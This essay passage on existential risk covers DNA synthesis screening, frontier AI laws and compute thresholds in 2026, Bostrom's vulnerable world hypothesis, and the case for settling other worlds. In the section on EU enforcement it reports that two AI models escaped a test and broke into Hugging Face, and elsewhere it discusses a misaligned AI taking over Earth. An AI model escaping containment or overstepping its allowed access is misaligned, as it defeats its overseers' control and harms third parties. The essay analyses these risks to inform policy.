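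More believed such measures could reduce accidents "among those willing to play this game", but expected less cautious or less benevolent developers to refuse. That is a serious weakness, because the greater danger is someone who deliberately builds a runaway replicator, and that person would leave the safeguards out.

Kurzweil answered that defences would deal with people who broke the rules. He pointed to computer viruses, which are artificial, copy themselves and spread through an almost unregulated industry, yet had been kept to a nuisance by antivirus software. One objection is that defenders usually write the fix after a virus has infected somebody, and there might be no second chance with a lethal pathogen. Kurzweil replied that people would work much harder against something that could kill them. They probably would, but the comparison is less reassuring now that AI can reliably turn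 known software flaws into working attacks.

### Having protection ready first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called the general principle "differential technological development". It means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. He doubted that anyone could block a useful technology for ever, but thought governments and funders could influence the order in which technologies appeared. For biology, he wanted to increase work on vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective equipment, and to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many countries had the means to attack.

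Without such a policy, the dangerous version of a technology may well come first. McAleese notes that engineers built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but have yet to generate electricity from controlled fusion. He says AI is similar, because a developer who wants a safe superintelligence has to work out both how to build it and how to align it, while a careless developer only has to work out how to build it.

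The principle works best for technologies that do little except protect. Respirators, air filters and germicidal lamps would be of little use to terrorists, and they work against many airborne pathogens, including new ones. Laboratories can also read the genetic material in a city's sewage and look for any sequence that is rapidly becoming more common, without knowing in advance which pathogen to expect.

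How much early detection helps depends on how fast infections double. If they double every three days, with nothing to slow them, one case becomes eight billion after 33 doublings, or about 14 weeks. A monitoring system that detects the disease once it has infected one person in 1,000 gives 30 days' warning before it reaches everybody, and one that detects it at one in 100,000 gives 50 days. Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity adds about ten days, which is useful for handing out respirators but far too short for developing a vaccine from scratch.

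AI is harder to classify. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be "among our best tools" for defending against careless or malicious ones. If so, companies building the most powerful AI could say that they were speeding up a protective technology. But people would also need protection from those same models, so the principle gives little guidance until someone can tell which AI work mainly helps defence. Research into detecting deception in models fairly clearly does, but it is less clear whether making models more capable does.

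### Drexler's active shield

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed an "active shield" against dangerous replicators. Large numbers of tiny machines spread throughout the environment would detect these replicators and take them apart, as white blood cells do with microbes. The shield would have to be in place beforehand, since an outbreak might leave no time to build it.

Occasional mistakes by the shield would do little harm, although Joy feared that it would attack living things. If it wrongly destroyed one bacterium in a million, the others would replace it within hours. The real danger is that all the defenders could make the same mistake, for example because a faulty rule identifies some common soil microbe as an enemy or because an intruder deliberately changes the rule.

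One remedy is to build defenders that cannot copy themselves. Phoenix and Drexler later argued that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, and the same reasoning applies to shields. A factory could make the defenders, and a faulty shield would then run out of machines. But the stockpile would have to be large enough for the outbreak. Freitas's replicators weigh millions of tonnes by the time heat begins to slow them, so a shield that cannot grow would have to find them much earlier.

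When Joy dismissed missile shields, he quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a complete defence against missiles might be possible in a century or so, but only through technology that would also produce far worse weapons. This is a good argument against the active shield, because anyone who can make machines that hunt one kind of replicator could probably make them hunt something else, but it is a poor argument against air filters or respirators.

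### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its published genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories buy it from specialist companies. That gives governments a convenient place to check. When a customer orders a sequence, the company confirms who the customer is and uses software to compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the sequence matches something dangerous more closely than anything harmless, an employee asks the customer what it is for. The company then ships the order, refuses it, or reports it to the authorities.

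Much of the screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen both orders and customers, and say they account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. In 2024 the US government published a framework requiring researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not cover buyers who used private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

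A company that does not screen DNA orders can greatly weaken the protection provided by those that do, because a well-informed attacker will look for a supplier that does not screen. Screening that covers 80 per cent of the market will therefore stop fewer than 80 per cent of would-be attackers. Very short pieces of DNA have also been exempt because they match too many harmless sequences. The American framework set the minimum length for screening at 200 units of genetic code and was due to lower it to 50 in October 2026. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines to make DNA themselves, so the manufacturers have to build screening into the machines.

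Screening can fail even at companies that practise it. In work made public in 2024, researchers led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. AI can make screening harder by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape stays much the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to produce tens of thousands of variants of 72 worrying proteins, on computers only, and found that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

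The update is encouraging because defenders found the vulnerability first and fixed most of it. Still, screening detects threats by their resemblance to known ones, so it is well suited to stopping an amateur from rebuilding an old virus but less suited to stopping a capable group with a new one, which is the more plausible route to extinction.

### Rules for frontier AI in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest law that directly governs frontier AI models, the most capable ones. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the dangers, and report serious incidents. The risks it must address include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of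 AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that its AI Office can now demand a company's technical documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and order the company to make changes or withdraw the model from sale. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, much as Joy would have wished. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the largest fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

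Regulators need staff and information to use these powers. The unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

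A bigger gap is that the act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so most of its rules may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research. If misaligned, such a model could do its first serious damage inside the company, before any customer had seen it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, send the state summaries of the risks they find in using models internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. But it does not let the state block a model,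 and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading AI company. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

There is no comparable federal law. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Two months later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement.

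### Limits on chips and computing power

Both the European and Californian laws use computing power to decide which models to regulate. It is an attractive measure because regulators can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. Computing power also depends on advanced AI chips, which only a few companies make, and governments can count these chips and license their sale.

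The United States has been extending its controls on this basis. It already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies can still evade such a rule by smuggling chips or using another company to conceal who the customer is, though very large numbers of chips are hard to hide for long.

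The number of chips a dangerous model would need matters more. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 32,000 chips would take about three months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A data centre with that many chips is large and visible, but the biggest have several times as many, and newer chips are faster.

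In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). If so, those models fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, however capable they are. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so the European rule is less likely to become outdated.

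The disclosure also worries people who hope for an international agreement. Some plans would let knowledge of better training methods spread, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for such plans. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,500 in two years. Inspectors could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to watch many more data centres, most of them doing harmless work.

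OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the model instead. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Companies would agree on a series of loss limits and would not go below each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

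Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities. An inspector would also need access to a company's most secret work to verify a model's loss. Regulators will probably still find computing power useful as a first filter for deciding which models to examine, but they cannot use it to establish that a small model is safe.

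### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". Companies would have to observe a waiting period like the one Lifland modelled, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The law would also moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

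These proposals address several gaps in the European and Californian rules. They cover models that never leave the company, and on-site inspectors could learn of a break-in directly instead of from a blog post. Amodei also argues that the rules must be compulsory, since one company refusing to comply would be enough to put the public at risk. To address the worry that China would catch up, he proposes controls on chips and on remote access to data centres, and better security against model theft.

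David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that a big laboratory can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Whether this is fair depends on which models the law covers. A rule that covered only the few most advanced models would barely affect small businesses. But if capable models need less and less computing power, regulators will have to lower the computing threshold at which the rules apply, and more companies will face the costs Sacks describes. Advocates of AI safety answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

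*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies would pay for the harm their products caused but would not need permission in advance. This works well when the harm is small enough to pay for. No company could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and after extinction there would be nobody to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst outcomes. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation to it. He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

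Critics who worry more about AI think the plan is far too weak. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, though he expects the judgements to be disputed because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. To slow progress, he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose abilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. Such a cap would not require anyone to decide when a model had become dangerous.

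The waiting period has drawn the sharpest criticism because it would cause a much shorter delay than Amodei says is needed. In his September essay he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months for each model. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's similar estimates.

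The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he interpreted Amodei as proposing to slow to 50. Häggström (2026) revises that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and repeats that the driver must stop. The comparison assumes that a precipice is nearby and that stopping is possible, and Amodei doubts both. But if Amodei is right that an extra year or two would make a large difference, his own waiting period is too short to provide that time.

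The prospects for any federal law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### If one discovery could destroy civilisation

All these measures let some violations through. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if the world could not tolerate any. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom attributed this largely to luck, since people cannot undo an invention.

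His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Until the relevant physics was worked out, nobody knew that a bomb would need rare and expensive material. If anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, governments could not have banned all three, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to use the weapon.

Ordinary policing would fail because it would have to stop almost every attack. If N people have the means and each independently has a chance p of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance each, the risk is 63 per cent a year. Halving the number of malicious people lowers it only to 39 per cent. If the police instead stop 99 attacks in 100, the yearly risk falls to 1 per cent, which still adds up to 63 per cent over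 a century. They would have to stop 999 in 1,000 to bring the risk for the century below 10 per cent.

Bostrom concluded that civilisation would probably not survive such a discovery in the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no world authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome destruction. He thought slowing dangerous research and reforming would-be attackers could help, but not enough. A weapon within reach of small groups would require extremely effective preventive policing. Dangers from states, such as an arms race in which striking first is safe, would require effective global governance.

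He described one form the policing might take, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would examine the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could have such a system for less than 1 per cent of its economic output.

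The main objection is that such powers could lead to a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Tyrannies have usually ended through revolt, defeat in war, or the death of a ruler and a struggle over the succession. Total surveillance would make revolt nearly impossible, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that the chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, but 25 per cent if it fell to one.

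Bostrom accepted that building the machinery for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it, but he replied that careful design could reduce that risk. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed, with names and faces removed where possible. He also argued that the danger of tyranny has to be weighed against the danger of leaving the world exposed. He did not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

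The safeguards might work in a country with strong courts and a free press, but they are less convincing for an authority that could overrule every government, because nobody outside it could stop it from changing its own rules. If permanent tyranny is counted as equal to extinction, Caplan's guesses imply that a single world state would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points to be worth creating. Bostrom's argument also covers disasters well short of extinction, since he counted civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of people died or if world output fell by more than half for over a decade. People could recover from such a disaster but might never recover from a perfect police state.

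How much supervision is needed depends on how easy the dangerous technology is to make. If it needs special equipment or rare skills, governments can supervise the laboratories and leave everyone else alone. DNA screening is a modest example. Only a weapon made from household goods would require watching every household. Inspectors of frontier AI could still concentrate on a few companies and data centres, though more efficient training is steadily making this harder. Such limited supervision is worth having whether or not Bostrom's hypothesis is true. Only strong evidence that a black ball was coming would justify total surveillance. Even then, some people would want communities beyond its reach, which is one argument for settling other worlds.

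## The case for settling other worlds

Rules and defences can fail, and after an extinction nobody would be left to improve them. People who favour settlement want part of humanity to live elsewhere in case these protections fail. Most see settlement as insurance and would continue prevention too.

### From nuclear war to engineered viruses

Louis Halle, a former American diplomat, was among the first to connect space travel with human survival. In a 1980 article in Foreign Affairs, he argued that space colonies would keep humanity safe in a global nuclear war. Distance would protect the colonists, since a warhead aimed at a city on Earth could not hurt anyone on the Moon.

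The astronomer Carl Sagan made the argument more general in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined many planets on which intelligent creatures discover science, quickly gain the power to destroy themselves, and then either learn restraint or die. He called this stage the "time of perils", a period of high existential risk that ends if the civilisation survives it. He thought every surviving civilisation would have to travel into space for "the most practical reason imaginable: staying alive" (quoted in Thorstad, 2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*). But he did not think space travel would be enough, and wrote that people would surely destroy themselves if they kept gaining power without gaining wisdom.

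Hawking applied the idea to genetic engineering. In his 2001 interview with Highfield, he said that in the long term he worried more about biology than about nuclear weapons, because people might create a virus that destroyed humanity, by accident or on purpose. He did not expect the human race to survive another thousand years unless it spread into space.

Hawking explained his reasoning in the BBC's Reith Lectures in January 2016. The chance of a disaster in any one year might be low, he said, but over the next thousand or ten thousand years it would add up to near certainty. If the annual chance were one in a thousand, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent over a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent over ten thousand. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, adds up to only 0.1 per cent over a thousand years, so Hawking's warning depends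 on dangers that people create. He also said that self-sustaining colonies were at least a century away and that people would have to be very careful until then.

Others wanted to preserve knowledge as well as lives. The journalist William Burrows and the chemist Robert Shapiro helped found the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which proposed keeping a copy of human knowledge at a base on the Moon. Even if the base were too small to repopulate the Earth, its records could help survivors rebuild.

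The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge is best known for predicting that machines would soon surpass human intelligence. In a 2007 talk he considered what might happen if they never did, and counted self-sufficient settlements off Earth among humanity's best hopes for long-term survival.

### Elon Musk's life insurance

The best-known advocate today is Elon Musk, founder of the rocket company SpaceX. In a 2017 article for the journal New Space, he wrote that he wasn't predicting imminent doom, but that something would eventually wipe people out if they stayed on Earth for ever. According to ChurchLeaders' *‘Sure. I’ll Be Saved. Why Not?’*, he told the satirical website the Babylon Bee that becoming a multi-planet species would be "like life insurance for life itself". He meant other species too, since animals can't build spaceships and settlers would bring them along.

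A settlement on Mars would not save the people on Earth, as Joy pointed out when he asked who would take responsibility for them. In this respect it is like life insurance, which pays someone other than the person who dies.

Musk returned to the subject in an interview with the American magazine Tablet, published at the start of December 2026. He named a natural disaster, a world war and uncontrolled AI as things that could destroy civilisation. He said the chance of one of them happening was not zero, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). He also feared a new dark age in which people forgot how to maintain modern technology, as western Europeans lost some of their engineering skills after the fall of Rome. To guard against this, he suggested storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space.

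The Ukrainian site Internetua notes in *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) that Musk has not explained how such archives would work. It adds that his history is too simple, because crafts and engineering continued to develop in other places. The collapse in western Europe was regional, and people elsewhere preserved much of what was lost there. If anything, this helps Musk's case, because a worldwide collapse would leave no unaffected region to do the same.

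Getting the knowledge back from the archive would probably be harder than launching it. Internetua cites an estimate of more than $900,000 to put a tonne of equipment into space, so ten tonnes might cost about $9 million, although landing them on the Moon or Mars would cost far more. People who had forgotten how to run a power station could hardly fetch a disc from the Moon. The archive would have to broadcast to simple receivers, or people living beside it would have to bring the knowledge back to Earth. An archive also does nothing about extinction unless some people survive to read it.

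### Gottlieb's argument, premise by premise

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) states the argument in three premises. A group of people is "independent" of another if a catastrophe that strikes one need not strike the other.

1. To cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation, a catastrophe must strike every group of people.
2. If the groups are independent, a single catastrophe is far less likely to strike them all.
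3. Settling space would make groups of people independent.

He concludes that settling space would make it far less likely that one catastrophe strikes everyone.

The premise that a catastrophe must strike every group is true almost by definition for extinction, but less obvious for the collapse of civilisation. If a catastrophe missed a few hundred people on Mars, they might survive but be unable to keep a modern civilisation going, so civilisation could still collapse.

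Most of the dispute is over whether settlement makes groups independent. Gottlieb accepts that no two groups are independent of every possible event. For example, if a physics experiment on Earth created a giant black hole, it might destroy the Moon as well. Settlements around other stars would be safer from disasters on Earth than settlements on the Moon or Mars, because they would be farther away. He also accepts Ord's view that a misaligned AI that overcame Earth would probably reach every settlement too.

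These exceptions lead to a distinction between shared risks, which strike all inhabited worlds if they strike any, and local risks, which can destroy one world and leave the others untouched. Gottlieb claims only that settlement removes local risk, and he says nobody ever thought it would remove the rest. He also defines colonising space as creating self-sustaining colonies. His premise depends on that condition, because a settlement that relies on Earth for spare parts will die if Earth does, whatever the cause.

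### The cost of settlement, and when to begin

Gottlieb considers the objection that settlement might reduce the risk of extinction but still be a poor use of money. If the world will spend only a fixed amount on survival, it should fund the set of projects that reduces the risk most, and settlement may be too expensive to include. Gottlieb replies that launches are becoming much cheaper. The space shuttle cost about $54,500 per kilogram, while SpaceX hopes to reach $10 with Starship. He also argues that some of the money for settlement would come from outside that budget, because many people find space inspiring and would not otherwise give money to prevent disasters.

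Launch prices are only part of the cost of a settlement, and the $10 figure is a target. Gottlieb's point about separate budgets is stronger, but it supports welcoming settlement more than paying for it. If enthusiasts will fund rockets for the adventure, people whose only concern is survival can spend their own money on something that would otherwise go unfunded.

The argument also doesn't establish that anyone should start now. Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, after which the brightening Sun will make it too hot. Anyone who wants humanity to outlast the Earth must favour leaving it at some point, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković calls settlement the only long-term option. But this reason would be just as good if people waited a few centuries for better rockets, so settlement is urgent only if the risk in the near future is high.

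Gottlieb argued in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) that settlement should start as soon as the technology is ready. He wrote that people don't wait until they are dying to buy health insurance, and that a self-sufficient settlement would probably take decades to build. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in ten years, it would be too late to begin.

That paper was a reply to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who opposes settling Mars because it would damage a place of great scientific interest. He also thought a colony would offer poor protection because settlers would take war and environmental destruction with them. Gottlieb answered that people on Mars might well have wars of their own, but a nuclear war on Earth would not necessarily spread to them.

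Gottlieb argued that survival can outweigh scientific interest. He imagined a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of curing cancer. Reaching the cure would destroy the pyramid, and the attempt would have only a 30 per cent chance of success. He thought most people would approve of trying, and should therefore approve of settling Mars, which he guessed had about the same chance of success.

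This is a fair answer to Stoner, because extinction would also end science. But it shows only that settling Mars is permissible. To show that people have a duty to do it, Gottlieb would have to establish that settling Mars is among the feasible projects that do most for human survival. He acknowledged that this would take a full comparison with other measures, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, but he did not attempt one. The 30 per cent was an illustrative assumption, not evidence that a colony would succeed.

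### Dangers that nobody has foreseen

Governments can regulate only the dangers they know about. Joy's 2000 article did not mention mirror bacteria, and today's lists of dangers probably have gaps too. Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe this century from unforeseen human-made dangers, the same as his estimate for engineered pandemics.

A settlement could protect people from dangers it wasn't designed for. Gottlieb argued that a colony would cover a wider range of threats than most precautions on Earth. A telescope that watches for asteroids is useless against a disease, he noted, whereas people on Mars would be far from both an asteroid strike and an outbreak on Earth. This may be the best reason to want a settlement even if prevention seems to be going well, since prevention can fail when nobody has thought of the danger.

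However, an unforeseen danger might threaten both worlds. Settlers would need advanced technology to stay alive, and they would exchange software and scientific results with Earth. If an apparently harmless experiment turned out to be deadly, laboratories on both planets might perform it in the same year. Nobody knows what share of the unforeseen risk is confined to one planet. If it were half, a second world as robust as Earth would remove nearly all of that half, or about 1.7 of the 3.3 percentage points in Ord's estimate. This would be a sizeable benefit, but both Ord's estimate and the one-half share are guesses.

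### Escape from a world tyranny

Settlement might also protect people from a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped in the 1970s that space would let small groups live beyond the reach of governments. Caplan's guesses about totalitarianism also support this idea, since an independent Mars would be a foreign country people could flee to, and its existence would show people on Earth that another way of life was possible.

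But Mars may not be far enough away to escape control from Earth. Gottlieb cites the writer Kevin Kohler, who looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and suggested that a government can still work if its messages take up to about three months to arrive and its armies up to about six. A radio signal reaches Mars in 22 minutes at most. An invasion would be slow, because the journey takes six to nine months with present rockets and good departure dates come only every 26 months. Even so, orders from Earth could reach the settlers, and force probably could too. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so even a message would take far longer than Kohler's limits allow.

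A settlement could serve as an escape from world tyranny only if it were independent before the tyranny began. A tyrant who already ruled the Earth could forbid launches, or stop sending supplies to a settlement that needed them. Countries can also keep some protection against world tyranny much more cheaply by declining to merge into one state. The argument from tyranny is therefore strongest for people who think a world government is coming anyway, perhaps because it is the only way to control some terrible weapon.

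### How much a second world would help

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the division between shared and local risk. Let c be the chance, over a century, of a shared catastrophe that destroys every world. If there is no such catastrophe, let each of n worlds have a chance q of being destroyed by a local one. The chance that all are lost is then

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Ord estimates the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If AI is entirely a shared risk and pandemics are entirely local, the formula puts the chance of losing everything with Earth alone at 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/30, or 13.0 per cent. A second world lowers it to 10.1 per cent. Halving the AI risk, with people still living only on Earth, would lower it further, to 8.2 per cent.

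Adding a third world would barely reduce the risk further, because the second already removes nearly all the local risk. However many worlds are settled, the total risk cannot fall below c, the risk they all share.

If half the AI risk is instead local, perhaps because some misaligned systems could not reach another planet or would have no reason to go there, the shared risk falls to 5 per cent. The local risk, which now includes the other 5 per cent of AI risk, rises to about 8.2 per cent. With Earth alone, the total is 12.8 per cent, a little lower than before because the two halves of the AI risk can now overlap. A second world lowers the total to 5.6 per cent, which is better than the 8.1 per cent that would come from halving all the AI risk on a single world.

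| Assumption about AI risk | One world | Two worlds | One world, AI risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 13.0% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Half shared, half local | 12.8% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The two strategies break even when a little more than a fifth of the AI risk is local. That is not a high threshold, so the argument for settlement can't be dismissed just because AI is the biggest danger and would probably cross space.

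The calculation overstates the case for settlement, however. It assumes that the second world exists throughout the century, that it is as robust as Earth, and that settling it creates no new dangers. It also treats every existential catastrophe as the destruction of a world, although Ord's figures include disasters that people would survive. And it leaves out the cost of each strategy.

The assumption about robustness matters most. Suppose instead that the settlement has a 30 per cent chance of outliving Earth after a local catastrophe, the figure Gottlieb used for success. The chance of losing everything is then 12.1 per cent if all the AI risk is shared and 10.4 per cent if half of it is local. Halving the AI risk is better than building the settlement in both cases. With half the AI risk local, the settlement would need about a 60 per cent chance of outliving Earth to do as well as halving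 the AI risk.

### Thorstad's model of the time of perils

Some advocates think settlement would do more than lower the risk for one century. If humanity spread widely enough, it might end the time of perils and survive for millions of years. Thorstad models what would have to be true for that to happen, building on earlier work by Ord and the researcher Thomas Adamczewski. He uses the model to question whether reducing existential risk is as valuable as many philosophers believe.

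In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose people can cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f but can do nothing about the risk in later centuries. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If one century is worth v, survival is worth v/r, since it secures this century and the chance of later ones. The product is f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. When the risk is high, the same fractional cut is more likely to prevent a disaster now, but another disaster will probably follow soon.

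The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, s, for ever. The value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N−1)·v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, and it is never more than f × v. The second term is the chance that the precaution prevents a catastrophe this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future after them. The second term can be enormous, but only if N is small and s is very low.

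The table gives the value, in centuries like the present one, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad writes that the reduction is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent, but his formula and table give 16. A value of 160 centuries requires a later risk of 0.01 per cent, so the conditions for an enormous value are even more demanding than he wrote.

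*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, explains the importance of N with an example. Someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life if they survive, should do almost anything to improve their odds. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time they had.

Thorstad objects only to the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value because of the vast number of people who might live in the future. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would still save about 160 million of the people now alive, on average, and he accepts that some precautions may be worth their cost for that reason alone.

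### Why Thorstad doubts that settlement would end the danger

Thorstad accepts that settlement would greatly reduce natural risks, because asteroids or supervolcanoes are very unlikely to devastate two planets in quick succession. But Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and on his figures, removing all natural risk would barely change that total. Settlement might also reduce the risk from climate change, which Ord put at 1 in 1,000. On his figures, most of the remaining risk comes from engineered diseases and misaligned AI.

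Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of the whole Earth and then be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". He finds it almost as hard to believe that people who could design a disease that killed everyone on Earth couldn't send it to another planet. His point about AI is persuasive, but his point about disease is weaker because it assumes an attacker who wants to kill the settlers too, and Hawking was also worried about accidents.

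Thorstad agrees that settlements around distant stars might be much safer, since their inhabitants could have years to prepare for trouble spreading from elsewhere. But he expects settling them to take many millennia. A delay that long would make N in his formula so large that getting through the present century would have almost no value.

Combining his model with the formula for shared and local risk shows the difficulty. If the risk is 20 per cent per century and all of it is local, which is the most favourable assumption, two equally robust worlds would lower the chance of losing everything to 4 per cent, three to 0.8 per cent and four to 0.16 per cent. Five would be needed to bring it below 0.1 per cent. If the shared risk alone were more than 0.1 per cent, no number of worlds would be enough. For settlement to end the time of perils, prevention would therefore have to remove almost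 all the shared risk first.

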